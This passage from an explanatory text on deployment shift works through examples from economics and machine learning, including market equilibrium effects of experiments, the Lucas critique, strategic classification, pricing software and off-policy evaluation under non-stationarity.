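| Attend only without the subsidy | 0.3% | −46,711 | −57,139 | −53,019 |

More than 97% of people make the same choice about college with or without the subsidy, yet their earnings change by thousands of dollars. People who never attend earn more because workers without college become scarcer, but the tax rise cancels that gain. A researcher who used either the people who always attend or those who never attend as an untreated baseline would mistake an effect of the policy for a background trend in wages.

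The bottom row shows people who don't attend college because of a tuition subsidy, which lowers the return to a degree and raises taxes on higher earners. Their loss is much smaller, about $880, when the model includes the effort and other non-financial burdens of college that they avoid. Methods that estimate a policy's effect on the people it "induces" to enrol usually assume that it causes nobody to skip college.

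Students' expectations determine how soon the wage effect shows up in enrolment. In the model, enrolment hardly rises even at first if students foresee the fall in graduate pay, but the early response is much closer to the fixed-wage figure if they assume that today's wages will last. A government could therefore see its forecast confirmed a year after the launch and still be wrong about the long run.

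The tenfold gap comes from a model, and no government has run the experiment. Heckman and colleagues fitted the model to American data and found the same pattern under other tax schedules and with tuition costs that rise with enrolment. But the size of the gap depends on how sharply graduate pay falls as graduates become more common, so an error in the model's estimate of that fall would change the gap. *General Equilibrium Cost Benefit Analysis of Education and Tax Policies* (Heckman, Lochner and Taber, 1999) also reports an overestimate of about ten times, but it adds little independent support because the same team used the same kind of model.

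### Job placement in France

Field evidence on this kind of effect is rarer because collecting it requires many separate markets. Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied 235 such markets in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* The French government paid private agencies to give intensive job counselling to young graduates who had been out of stable work for at least six months. Such a programme might create jobs or fill them faster, or it might only help its clients get jobs that other applicants would have got.

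The researchers randomised in two stages. They first sorted the areas into 47 groups of five similar areas and, within each group, randomly assigned each area a different share of eligible job seekers to be offered the programme: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then randomly chose which job seekers would get the offer. The areas assigned 0% show what happens to job seekers when nobody nearby has the programme, which an experiment inside a single town cannot show.

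J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised evaluations, summarised the results in a 2013 brief. After eight months, job seekers offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than people in the same areas without an offer, which is the comparison an ordinary experiment would make. But the people without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a long-term job than job seekers in areas with no programme. Compared with having no programme, the offer therefore raised a person's probability of having a long-term job by only 0.4 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

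Only 35% of the people with an offer enrolled. If displacement hurt everyone in a programme area equally, as Crepon and colleagues assume, enrolling raised a person's chances by 2.5/0.35 = 7.1 points, or about 5 points after displacement. Everyone else, including the 65% who had an offer but did not enrol, lost 2.1 points. Counselling thus helped the people who used it, as one would conclude from a satisfied client or an agency's own records, but the programme as a whole achieved very little.

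Displacement was worst where jobs were scarce. In the most competitive markets, people who were not offered the programme were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job than similar people in areas with no programme. After twelve months, the gains for people who were offered it had disappeared everywhere.

The study measures displacement only among eligible young graduates. In slides from the year before, Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) asked whether that was the right labour market, since graduates also compete with older and less educated workers. A loss spread over so many people would be too small per person to detect, so the 2.1 points may leave out part of the displacement.

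### Finding the slope with small payment changes

Most platforms do not have 235 separate markets. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2020) shows how a platform with one large market can estimate the effect of raising pay for all its workers while barely disturbing that market.

A ride-hailing company wants more drivers on the road. Each driver decides whether to drive that day based on the payment per job and how much work to expect. If the company raises the payment for a few drivers, they respond only to the extra money. If it raises the payment for everyone, more drivers share the same passengers, so each gets less work and the response is smaller. The company could instead change everyone's payment from day to day and compare the days, but rain or a football match would affect the results far more than any modest change in payment.

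Wager and Xu's company randomly raises the payment slightly for about half the drivers and lowers it slightly for the rest. Suppose the payment is $20 and half of all potential drivers work. The company offers $20.50 to one half and $19.50 to the other, and 51% of the first group and 49% of the second work. The raise and the cut roughly cancel, so the total number of drivers working stays about the same. The difference between the groups gives the marginal response, Δ, which is how much a driver's probability of working changes per dollar when only that driver's payment changes. Here the payments differ by $1 and the shares working differ by 2 percentage points, so Δ is 0.02.

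The next step converts Δ into the slope the company needs. Write μ for the share of drivers who work, p for the payment and q(μ) for the amount of work per active driver, which falls as μ rises. Drivers respond to expected revenue, so μ = F(p × q(μ)) for some increasing function F. Differentiating with respect to p gives:

dμ/dp = F′ × [ q + p × q′(μ) × dμ/dp ]

The marginal response is the part that leaves the amount of work alone, so Δ = F′ × q. Substituting and solving gives:

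dμ/dp = Δ / (1 + R), where R = (pΔ/μ) × E

E is the percentage fall in work per driver when the number of drivers rises by 1%. In the example, pΔ/μ = 20 × 0.02/0.5 = 0.8. If passengers are scarce and extra drivers only divide up the same jobs, E is close to 1, R is about 0.8 and the true slope is about 0.02/1.8 = 0.011. A $1 rise for everyone brings out another 1.1% of potential drivers, instead of the 2% estimated from the experiment alone. If passengers are so plentiful that every driver is always busy, E is close to zero and the experiment needs no correction.

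Tracing the feedback gives the same result. A $1 rise first brings out 2 points more drivers, an increase of 4% on the original 50. Each driver then gets about 4% less work, which has the same effect as an 80-cent pay cut, so 1.6 points stop working. That leaves more work for the others, so 1.28 points return, and so on until the net increase settles at 1.1 points.

Δ comes from the experiment, and μ and p come from ordinary records. E has to come from what the company already knows about how much work each driver gets for given numbers of drivers and passengers. Wager and Xu argue that a company can plausibly model its own dispatch system but cannot foresee how thousands of drivers will react to a new payment. If the company assumed E = 0.5 when the truth was 1, it would estimate the slope at 0.014, almost 30% too high, and collecting more data on payments would not correct the error.

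The method also assumes that drivers affect one another only through the total number at work, that each reacts to average conditions, and that the market is large. A larger market makes the estimate of Δ more precise. With payments 50 cents above and below $20, one day with 10,000 drivers gives a standard error of about 0.01, half of Δ itself. With a million observations, the standard error falls to 0.001.

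Once it has the slope, the company can work out whether a higher payment would raise its profit. It can then adjust the payment slightly and repeat the experiment. In Wager and Xu's simulation, a platform that started at a payment of 30 quickly settled near the best value, about 17. A rival method that changed everyone's payment each day also ended with a reasonable estimate, but it lost much more money because it had to try many bad payments.

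Repeated small steps depend on estimating a slope with the right sign, and an uncorrected experiment may get the sign wrong. Dhaouadi, Johari and Weintraub (2023), in *Price Experimentation and Interference in Online Platforms*, prove this for a shop that tests a higher price on some of its products. Suppose each product costs $6, sells for $10 and has 100 buyers. If all the prices rose slightly, each product would lose 20 buyers per dollar of increase, so its profit would change by 100 − 4 × 20 = +20 per dollar. In the test, some customers switch from the more expensive products to the cheaper ones, and the gap between the two groups grows by, say, 30 buyers per dollar. The shop then calculates 100 − 4 × 30 = −20 and lowers its prices, although raising them would have increased profit.

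### Direct and price-carried effects

Munro, Wager and Xu (2023), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, extend the approach to treatments other than payments, such as vouchers or reminders. They assume that one person's treatment affects other people only through market prices. The effect of treating slightly more people then consists of a direct effect, with prices held fixed, and an indirect effect on everyone through the change in prices.

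An ordinary randomised trial estimates the direct effect, since treated and untreated people face the same prices. The indirect effect follows from the requirement that the market clear. Treating more people changes excess demand, which is demand minus supply. The price must then move far enough to bring excess demand back to zero, and the price change alters outcomes. With a single good:

indirect effect = − (effect of price on outcomes / effect of price on excess demand) × effect of treatment on excess demand

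For the nursery voucher, the outcome is whether a family uses a nursery. At a fixed fee, the voucher raises demand by 0.12 per family. A $1 rise in the fee lowers use by 0.01 per family and excess demand by 0.015 per family. The indirect effect is therefore −(−0.01/−0.015) × 0.12 = −0.08. Adding the direct effect of 0.12 gives a total effect of 0.04, or 40 places among 1,000 families, as before.

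The trial measures both effects of the voucher in that calculation but neither effect of the price, because everyone in it faced the same fee. Munro and colleagues therefore add a second randomisation, in which the platform raises or lowers each participant's price by a small random amount during the trial, for example through its fees. Comparing people with higher and lower prices gives the two price effects, which are forms of price elasticity. With several goods, the same formula holds with matrices in place of single numbers.

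The price changes must be small enough to leave the market undisturbed, so as the sample grows, the error in the estimated indirect effect shrinks more slowly than the error in the estimated direct effect. Even for the direct effect, calculating an exact confidence interval requires the elasticities, because the market price varies slightly with the random make-up of the sample.

Their simulated example is a market for freelance work. Half of the 2,000 participants sell their labour, and a reminder raises the chance that an active freelancer takes a second job from 30% to 70%. The direct effect on a freelancer's revenue is about 0.224, in units where a job sells for between 1 and 2. The extra work also lowers the market price, which has an indirect effect of −0.173. The total effect is 0.051, less than a quarter of the direct effect that a standard trial would estimate.

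The simulation satisfies the method's assumptions by design, so it confirms that the calculation works but cannot show how often real markets behave this way. Munro and colleagues note that the method does not cover markets in which single firms are large enough to set prices. A large programme also does not always change prices much. They cite research that found meaningful price effects from transfers of goods in Mexico, and other research that found minimal effects from a large cash-transfer programme in Kenya.

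### Advertisers who change their bids

Bottou and colleagues left advertisers' reactions out of their main estimates for Bing, but they worked out how to include them for small changes, assuming each advertiser chooses the bid that is best for its own business.

An advertiser who values a click at v wants to maximise v times the number of clicks minus the total payment. At the best bid, bidding slightly more would bring extra clicks worth exactly what they cost. An analyst can therefore infer v from the log. If raising the best bid by one cent would bring 10 more clicks a day and cost $6 more, the advertiser must value a click at 60 cents.

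When the search engine changes how it scores advertisements, an advertiser's old bid no longer satisfies that condition. Bottou and colleagues differentiate the condition for all advertisers at once, because each one's clicks depend on the others' bids. They then solve the resulting linear equations for the change in each bid. For example, the total effect on revenue is the effect with bids held fixed, plus the change in each bid times the effect on revenue of a unit change in that bid, summed over advertisers. Importance weighting can estimate the quantities needed for this calculation if the log contains small random variations in scores and bids.

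This approach is called quasi-static, a term from thermodynamics. It assumes that the search engine changes its settings so slowly that advertisers have always finished adjusting. Real advertisers may revise their bids once a month, work to a fixed budget or misjudge what a click is worth to them, which would make the calculated bids wrong. Users need separate treatment because a formula for the best bid doesn't describe someone who gradually stops looking at advertisements.

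### Why a slope may not describe a large change

All three methods estimate the effect of a small change from the present equilibrium. Suppose the nurseries in the voucher example run out of suitable buildings at 620 places. A $3 voucher would raise the fee by $2 and add 10 places, so a careful experiment around today's $40 fee would predict 40 more places from a $12 voucher. Data from fees near $40 would not reveal the limit, which the nurseries would reach with a $6 voucher. The other $6 would only raise the fee further, to $50, so the full voucher would add 20 places.

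Slopes can also change gradually. In the freelance market, the slope is 0.051 when half the freelancers get the reminder. That happens to be very close to the effect of going from none to all of them, which is 0.052 according to the model's equations. But the slope is 0.066 when nobody has the reminder yet, so a platform that extrapolated from that slope would overestimate the effect of a full launch by about 27%.

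Arkhangelsky and Rutgers (2025), in *Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets*, find the same limit in markets that run on a published rule, such as university admissions. Suppose a fee waiver attracts more applicants to a university with a fixed number of places. The admission cutoff rises, and students who would have narrowly got in are now rejected. An analyst who knows the rule can identify these students and measure what they lose by comparing students just above and just below the old cutoff. The analyst can therefore evaluate a small extension of the waiver using data from a single equilibrium, without varying the policy.

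A large extension would move the cutoff far enough that some students would get places that nobody like them had held before, so the data would contain no outcomes for similar students in those places. Arkhangelsky and Rutgers reach this conclusion even though they assume that the analyst sees every application and that students affect one another only through the cutoff. Any forecast for a large reform therefore needs an additional assumption about how these students would fare.

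A company that can change its policy gradually can get around the difficulty by measuring the slope again after every step, as Wager and Xu's platform does. Each measurement reflects only the adjustments the market has had time to make. If drivers respond within a day but take months to buy or sell their cars, measurements taken after daily steps will capture only the short-run response. Some policies, such as opening a new bridge, also can't be introduced in small steps.

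### Trading against recorded prices

Traders usually test a strategy by running it on recorded prices, a method called backtesting. The test assumes that the strategy could have bought any amount at the recorded price. But its buying would have pushed the price up by using up the cheapest offers and leading other traders to raise theirs. A backtest therefore calculates profit from prices that leave out the effect of the strategy's own orders.

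For large orders, which traders normally split into many small ones over hours or days, the usual estimate of this market impact is the square-root law:

impact ≈ daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

Daily volatility is the typical size of a day's price change. For a share with a volatility of 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%. An order ten times as large, for 10% of the volume, moves it by about 0.63%, roughly three times as much.

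Suppose a strategy correctly predicts that a share will rise by 0.3%. If the impact builds up along the same curve as the order proceeds, it raises the average purchase price by two thirds of the final impact. For an order of 1% of daily volume, this added cost is 0.13%, and the strategy keeps a little over half of its predicted gain. At 10% of volume, the added cost is 0.42%, and the strategy loses money even before the cost of selling. Total profit peaks at an order of about 2.3% of volume and falls to zero at about 5%. The backtest would show profit growing in proportion to order size without limit.

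Small orders are a poor guide to large ones here too, but the error is in the opposite direction. A trader who saw the 0.2% impact at 1% of volume and scaled it up in proportion would expect 2% at 10% of volume, about three times the actual impact. The law is useful because it describes the whole curve. For years, researchers disagreed about whether the exponent is one half in every market or varies from share to share.

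Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the Square-Root Price Impact Law Hold Universally?*, tested this with eight years of Tokyo Stock Exchange records covering every trading account and all liquid shares. They found an exponent of one half, within statistical error, both for individual shares and for individual traders. This is strong evidence for the shape of the average impact curve in one large market. A single order can do far better or worse than the average because other news moves the price at the same time. The records also include only orders that traders chose to place, and traders tend to avoid large orders when a market is thin. A strategy that bought regardless of conditions could therefore face a higher impact than the curve implies.

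## When other agents change their behaviour in response

The square-root law summarises how other traders responded to orders in the past. If one strategy came to place a large share of a market's orders, those traders would have reason to study it and might respond differently. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, similarly argued that a regularity in past data may not hold after a change in economic policy, because it partly reflects how people responded to the policy of the time.

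### The Lucas critique

The large economic models that Lucas criticised calculated the next period's economy from the present one, the government's policy, random shocks and fixed numbers called parameters. Economists estimated the parameters from past data, then put a new policy into the equations to see what would follow. Lucas objected that the parameters summarise decisions by households and firms, which depend on what they expect. A new policy changes what it makes sense to expect, so it changes the decisions and therefore the parameters. He argued that simulations that keep the old parameters can therefore provide "no useful information as to the actual consequences of alternative economic policies".

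Household spending is one of the cases he discusses. Suppose people spend 90% of the steady income they expect over the coming years. Most changes in pay have been temporary, so people who earn an extra $100 in one year raise their estimate of their steady income by only about $33 and spend $30 more. An economist correctly measures this response as 30 cents of spending per extra dollar. The government then promises every household an extra $100 a year permanently. If people believe the promise, their expected steady income rises by the full $100 and they immediately spend $90 more, three times the $30 the economist would forecast from the past data.

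Lucas's argument rests on the difference between the true parameters before and after the policy change, which is a form of deployment shift. He says explicitly that his argument does not rest on errors in the estimated parameters, so better estimation would not have helped.

He also argued that accurate forecasts do not show that a model is fit for evaluating policy. Forecasters at the time regularly adjusted their equations to correct for recent errors and seldom used data from before 1947. Such adjustments can keep forecasts for the next few months accurate even if the model's parameters are drifting, but they do not help predict the effects of an untried policy.

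The Lucas critique establishes that parameters can change, but not by how much. Keynesian economists questioned its practical importance. They tested whether people's behaviour had shifted when policy changed, and they generally attributed the simultaneous rise in unemployment and inflation in the 1970s to other causes. Lucas himself expected people to adapt slowly in most cases, so an old estimate may remain useful for a while. How long depends on how much people gain by adapting and how hard it is for them to do so.

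### A lender whose cutoff becomes known

Computer scientists study these incentives under the name strategic classification. In the basic model, a decision-maker announces a rule that scores people on their features, such as income or phone use. Each person then chooses the features that maximise the benefit of the resulting decision minus the cost of changing them.

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 600. Its log contains 1,000 approved applicants, 900 of whom repaid. The cutoff then becomes public. A loan is worth $50 to an applicant, and each extra point on the score costs $1 to obtain. The 200 people with scores from 550 to 599 can therefore reach 600 for no more than the loan is worth. They all do so, and 80% of them repay. The lender now approves 1,200 applicants, of whom 900 + 160 = 1,060 repay, so the repayment rate falls from 90% to 88.3%.

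The lender could not have found this in its log, which has no repayment records for people below the cutoff. Even if it had lent to some of them at random and learned that 80% repay, it would not have known that they were about to move above the cutoff. Its rule did not change, so every importance weight is 1 and the estimated repayment rate stays at 90%.

The response can also be beneficial. If the 200 applicants raised their scores by paying off old debts, they might become safer borrowers. If 92% of them repaid, the overall rate would rise to 90.3%. Chen, Chen and Li (2024) study this kind of genuine effort in *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents*. For example, a college that rewards language scores may get students who do better in their courses because they have studied the language.

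If the higher scores are only cosmetic, the model suggests the lender should raise its cutoff to 650. Applicants who would otherwise score between 600 and 649 will pay to reach the new cutoff, while those below 600 would have to spend more than the loan is worth to them. The lender gets back its original 1,000 borrowers and its 90% repayment rate. But some of those borrowers have each spent up to $50 to qualify for a loan they used to get without that expense.

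Lenders more often keep their rules secret and retrain their models on recent data. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes retraining as the standard remedy for changing data of every kind. But people can change their behaviour again in response to each new model.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested whether a decision-maker could instead predict people's responses in advance. They built a smartphone app that imitated the "digital credit" apps common in Kenya, which set loan amounts based on how applicants use their phones. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the paper (2020), reports that 1,557 people took part. The app paid them according to their phone use. Weekly payments averaged roughly $5, about the size of a typical digital loan.

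In their model, a person has some natural level of each behaviour, such as the number of texts she sends in a week. Moving away from that level costs her more and more the further she goes. With a single behaviour x, a natural level x₀ and a payment of β for each unit, she chooses x to maximise:

βx − (c/2) × (x − x₀)²

Sending one more text earns her β and costs her c × (x − x₀), so she keeps texting until the two are equal, at x = x₀ + β/c. Suppose the app pays 2 shillings a text. A person with c = 0.1 sends 20 more texts than usual and earns 40 extra shillings, while a person with c = 0.4 sends 5 more and earns 10.

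If everybody had the same c, the app could subtract 40 shillings from every payment and the manipulation would do no harm. But people differ in c, so the payments partly reflect who finds it easy to send texts. Halving the rate to 1 shilling reduces the two gains to 10 and 2.5 shillings. The gap between the two people falls to a quarter of its size, from 30 shillings to 7.5, while texts keep half their weight. A good rule therefore puts less weight on behaviours that some people can easily change.

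Nothing in an ordinary statistical method makes it do this. LASSO, which Björkegren and colleagues used as their baseline, shrinks the weights in a rule and drops the features that predict least well. In a simulation with two behaviours, it dropped the one that was hard to manipulate and kept the easy one, which predicted better in data from people with no incentive to change their behaviour.

To estimate how hard each behaviour was to manipulate, the researchers randomly assigned participants to simple rules that paid them for behaviours such as making calls or receiving texts, then measured how much each behaviour changed. Participants found outgoing communication easier to change than incoming, and texts easier than calls. They could change the average length of their calls more easily than the variation in length. People who considered themselves good with technology generally found manipulation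 easier.

The researchers then used these costs to train "strategy-robust" rules, which minimise the prediction error expected after people have responded. In the final phase, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Some participants also saw the details of the rule. The strategy-robust rules were more accurate on average than the LASSO rules. Revealing the details reduced the performance of the LASSO rules by 23% (standard error 5.9 points), but that of the robust rules by only 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points).

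This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers deployed both kinds of rule on people with money at stake. It also shows that the responses were predictable enough to be useful. But the participants were playing for only a few dollars, and nobody had to repay a loan. Someone who needs a large loan might put in more effort or pay an expert for help. Björkegren and colleagues warn that a rule built on wrong assumptions about people's responses could perform much worse than an ordinary one.

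### Coupons for reluctant customers

The Kenyan app was designed to predict a fact about each person. Many policies are instead designed to find the people whom an action will affect most. *Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic* (Munro, 2022) shows that even a perfectly randomised experiment can give misleading results for such policies.

In his main example, half of a shop's customers always buy, which earns the shop $10 each, or $5 if they use a coupon. The other half are reluctant. They never buy without a coupon, but 75% of them buy with one, for an average profit of $3.75 per reluctant customer. The shop cannot see which group a customer belongs to, but it can see how long the customer leaves the product in the online cart. Reluctant customers leave it there for several minutes, while the others buy at once.

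The shop first gives coupons to a random half of all customers. The experiment shows that a coupon raises profit by $3.75 among customers who hesitate and lowers it by $5 among those who don't. The obvious policy is to give coupons to all customers who hesitate and no others. The shop would expect this policy to earn 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3.75 = $6.875 per customer, based on the experiment.

Once hesitation earns a coupon, some of the customers who always buy will hesitate too. Munro assumes that hesitating costs each of them between $0 and $10 in bother, with the amounts spread evenly over that range. Since the coupon saves $5, half of them hesitate, and the shop earns only $5.625 per customer. The experiment didn't show this because it assigned coupons at random, so nobody could gain by hesitating.

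The shop can do slightly better by giving a coupon to only some of the customers who hesitate. If each of them gets one with probability d, hesitation is worth 5d dollars on average and a share d/2 of the always-buyers find it worthwhile. Average profit is then:

profit = 5 + 1.875d − 1.25d²

The last term is the loss from always-buyers who use coupons, and it is also the deployment shift. It grows with the square of d because a more generous policy attracts more imitators and gives each of them a better chance of a coupon. Profit is highest, at $5.703, when d = 0.75. The shop should therefore sometimes refuse a coupon to a customer who hesitates, although coupons are still profitable on average in that group. This policy earns just 8 cents more than d = 1, whereas the original forecast was wrong by $1.25.

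In Munro's second example, the shift goes in the other direction. A firm earns $5 from each customer. Offering a product upgrade raises that to $10 for sophisticated customers but lowers it to $1 for naive ones, whom the offer annoys. The firm makes the offer only to people who have completed a training course. Half of the sophisticated customers would take the course anyway, and the offer persuades another quarter to take it, while naive customers never do. A randomised experiment would imply a profit of $6.25 per customer from this policy, but the actual profit is $6.875 because the extra people who take the course are all sophisticated customers.

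To see whether people respond this way, Munro ran a survey on MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Two groups of 316 people said whether they liked mathematics and then saw an optional algebra problem. With no incentive to solve it, 41% of the first group answered correctly. With a $1 bonus for a correct answer, 59% of the second group did. Among people who did not like mathematics, the share rose from 29% to 48%, so a correct answer became a weaker sign that someone liked the subject.

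The survey shows that a dollar is enough to change the behaviour that a rule relies on. It is weaker evidence about profits, because Munro supplied the values of treating each kind of person. Also, 43% of the first group said they liked mathematics, compared with 49% of the second. This difference makes a correct answer in the second group look more informative than it otherwise would, which hides part of the damage to targeting.

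### When the cutoff depends on rivals

The shop can print any number of coupons, so one customer's trick does not reduce another's chance of getting one. But if a college has a fixed number of places, its cutoff rises when applicants raise their scores, as it did when a fee waiver attracted more applicants.

Suppose 100 people apply for 30 places, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the cutoff is 70. Half of the applicants at every score level then get access to coaching that adds up to 20 points. If the cutoff stayed at 70, the 25 coached applicants with unaided scores above 50 could all get in, and another 15 would get in without coaching. A model that accounts for coaching but not for competition would therefore predict 40 admissions to 30 places.

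The cutoff has to rise to 80. At that level, 20 coached applicants with unaided scores of 60 or more get in, along with 10 uncoached applicants who scored above 80. Five uncoached people with scores in the 70s lose their places to five coached people with unaided scores in the 60s. If everyone could add 20 points, the cutoff would rise to 90 and the same 30 people would get in as if nobody had been coached. They would gain nothing from the coaching, but many of them would be rejected if they skipped it while everyone else took it.

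*Policy Learning with Competing Agents* (Sahoo and Wager, 2022) models such a college over many years. The college gives fixed weights to grades and test scores, and applicants respond to those weights and to the previous year's cutoff. The college then sets the new cutoff at the score that fills its places. In equilibrium, applicants' responses to a cutoff produce that same cutoff.

Changing the weights affects who gets in at a given cutoff, partly because applicants respond to the new weights, and it also moves the cutoff. Sahoo and Wager estimate both effects by adapting the method that Wager and Xu used for drivers' pay. The college slightly varies the weights and the cutoff it announces to each applicant.

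They tested the method on simulated applicants based on a survey of 14,915 American students who were in eighth grade in 1988. The college can accept 30% of applicants. The first approach runs a randomised trial of admission and assumes that students will not respond to the resulting rule. The second accounts for students' responses but not for the moving cutoff, and the third accounts for both. The table shows the average result per applicant for three goals, each with its own scale.

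| What the method accounts for | Months of enrolment | Academic ability | Access for poorer students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited places only | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.63 |
| Students' responses only | 5.10 | 2.65 | 1.71 |
| Both | 5.95 | 2.77 | 2.71 |

Whether competition matters depends heavily on the college's goal. When the goal is months of enrolment, accounting for responses raises the result by 27%, and also accounting for the cutoff raises it by a further 17%. If it is academic ability, all three methods perform about equally well.

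In the simulation, richer students can raise their grades more easily and also stay enrolled for longer. The best rule for enrolment therefore puts a high weight on grades, because they indicate who is rich, and does not try to prevent manipulation. A college might reject such a rule as unfair even though it achieves the stated goal.

These results depend on Sahoo and Wager's assumptions about how hard it would be for each student to improve their grades and test scores, which the survey did not record. They also reduced the students to eight representative types to keep the computation manageable. The simulation shows that a college can lose a lot by ignoring competition, but it does not measure how much a real college would lose.

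### Implausible jumps and noisy responses

Models of perfectly rational applicants predict some strange behaviour, such as a large drop in an applicant's score when the cutoff rises slightly. In one of Sahoo and Wager's examples, an applicant has an unaided score of 3. Raising it by d points reduces her utility by 0.1 × d², and winning a place increases it by 1. If the cutoff is 6.1, she raises her score by 3.1 points, because she loses only 0.96 by doing so. If the cutoff is 6.2, she would lose 1.02, so she leaves her score at 3.

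If many applicants are like her, the cutoff may never settle. A high cutoff makes them all give up, which lowers the next year's cutoff. They then all try again, which raises it. Real applicants are unlikely to move together so precisely.

In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), Jagadeesan and colleagues object more broadly that the standard model has stable solutions only if everyone is perfectly strategic, and that the rules it recommends can do great harm when people behave differently. For example, the lender that raised its cutoff to 650 expected applicants with scores between 600 and 649 to improve them. If 100 of these applicants never hear about the change, the lender rejects them, although it used to approve them.

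Jagadeesan and colleagues also point to the data from Kenya, where participants who saw the details of a rule tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who did not see the details often changed it in the wrong direction.

They instead model responses as noisy, so that people in the same position do different things. Suppose each of the lender's applicants believes the cutoff is 580, 600 or 620, with equal probability. An applicant with a score of 575 reaches the true cutoff of 600 if she believes either of the higher figures, so two thirds of such applicants get a loan. At a score of 555, only those who believe the correct figure get one, because reaching 620 would cost $65. At 545, nobody does. The response now declines in steps instead of all at once, and with a wider variety of beliefs it would decline smoothly. Some people also spend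 money on raising their scores and still get no loan, which cannot happen in the perfectly rational model.

Sahoo and Wager put the noise in the exam scores instead, so applicants know the rule but cannot fully control how they score. By their formula, the jump in the example disappears if the noise has a standard deviation above about 1.1 points. Above about 1.6 points, the cutoff also settles over time, because a change in one year's cutoff produces a smaller change in the next year's.

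Noise makes the models more realistic, but modellers still have to estimate how much there is, and the amount may change over time. Chen and colleagues note that consulting firms and online forums collect past decisions and work out the rules behind them. Applicants who all follow the same advice will make fewer errors, and the errors they still make will be similar. Their response to a policy could therefore be smooth in the first year and sharper later.

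In their own solution, Chen and colleagues suppose that an applicant considers only a few options, such as three levels of test score, and cares about the chance of success at each. A rule with thousands of parameters then affects her only through those three chances. If the chances have varied enough in earlier rounds of decisions, a statistical model can learn from those rounds how often applicants choose each option, without assuming that they choose rationally or in any other particular way.

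### Rivals that use software

Human error is a weaker reason to expect smooth responses when the other agents are computer programs. A pricing program, for example, can check a competitor's price every few minutes and apply the same rule each time.

Two hypothetical petrol stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a profit of 10 cents a litre, so each earns €500 a day. One of them cuts its price by 2 cents. If the other station's manager reacts only the next morning, the first station might sell 8,000 litres that day and earn €640. If the other station has software that matches the cut within minutes, the first still sells about 5,000 litres and earns €400. A log from the days of manual pricing would show the cut adding €140 a day, but against the software the same cut reduces profit by €100 a day.

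When each station will immediately match the other's price cuts, neither has much reason to cut, so both may keep their prices high without any agreement between them.

Stephanie Assad and colleagues found a similar pattern among German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing software in the late 2010s. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. The software's effect on one station therefore depended on the other station's choice, as in the marketplace where sellers adopted a new listing format. Records from early adopters, whose competitors still set prices by hand, would have been a poor guide to what happened when adoption spread. The researchers had no list of adopters and inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, so they may have misclassified some stations.

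Programs are easier to study than people in that they can be copied and tested repeatedly. A firm with a copy of its competitor's software could run a new pricing policy against it thousands of times before using it on customers. Usually, though, the firm has only the competitor's past prices, which show how the program responded to the old policy. If the program also learns from experience, even an exact copy would gradually go out of date, because the competitor's version would keep learning from the new prices.

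## When the policy's own actions change its future environment

If a competitor's pricing program learns from the prices a seller charges today, it will behave differently next month. Past decisions also affect how worn a machine is and what viewers like. These are examples of what Chandak and colleagues call active non-stationarity. Similarly, a clinic that prescribes an antibiotic too freely may breed resistant infections, making the drug less effective for later patients. The non-stationarity is hybrid when passive changes, such as more patients in winter, also occur.

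### A robot that wears out its motors

In their robot example, where walking earns 8 a day and running 10, suppose each day of running reduces all later earnings by 5%. A robot that always runs earns 10 on the first day, 9.50 on the second and 9.03 on the third. Its total after n days is:

10 × (1 − 0.95^n) / 0.05

Running earns about 80 over 10 days, the same as walking. Over 20 days it earns 128, while walking earns 160. The best plan for 20 days is to walk for the first 15 and run for the last five, when little time remains for the wear to matter. This plan earns 165.

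On any single day, however, running earns 25% more than walking, no matter how worn the motors are. After nine days of running, the robot can earn 6.30 by running again or 5.04 by walking. A controller that attributes the decline to outside causes would therefore make the robot run every day. New data would not correct this mistake, because running would still earn more than walking on each new day.

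### Forecasting the wear from a log

Chandak and colleagues propose an algorithm, OPEN, that estimates how a target policy would perform over a future period when its own actions affect the environment. Suppose the logging policy runs on a random 10% of days and the target policy would run on 90%. If the motors are still nearly new when the target policy takes over, a day is worth 10 with running and 8 without. The target policy's expected value on its first day is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8, compared with 8.2 for the logging policy.

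Step 1 uses ordinary importance weighting to estimate what the target policy would have earned on each past day. A day of running gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a day of walking gets 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The estimate for day i is e_i = w_i × r_i, where w_i is the day's weight and r_i is its earnings. With new motors, the estimate is 90 after a run and about 0.9 after a walk. The estimates average 9.8, which is the correct value, but each day's estimate is far from it.

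Step 2 corrects for the fact that the logging policy caused the changes between days. Since that policy runs on one day in ten, the robot's earning power falls by only 0.5% a day on average:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.995

The target policy will wear the motors much faster. OPEN therefore uses the weight for day i a second time, to make the days of running count for more in the change from day i to day i + 1:

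0.9 × (1/9) × 1 + 0.1 × 9 × 0.95 = 0.955

The corrected decline is 4.5% a day, the rate the target policy would cause. Chandak and colleagues call this double counterfactual reasoning because it involves estimating both what the target policy would have earned on a given day and what condition the robot would have been in if that policy had run it the day before.

Step 3 uses regression to estimate the factor of 0.955 from the noisy daily estimates, and Step 4 applies the factor repeatedly to forecast the coming days. Over 20 days, the forecast for the target policy is 131, while the logging policy would earn 156 if it stayed in place. For the target policy, an estimate that ignores the wear gives 20 × 9.8 = 196, and one that extends the log's own decline of 0.5% a day gives 187. Both of these estimates are above 156, so the switch looks worthwhile under either method, although the robot's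 owner would earn about 25 less by making it.

### Why ordinary regression is biased here

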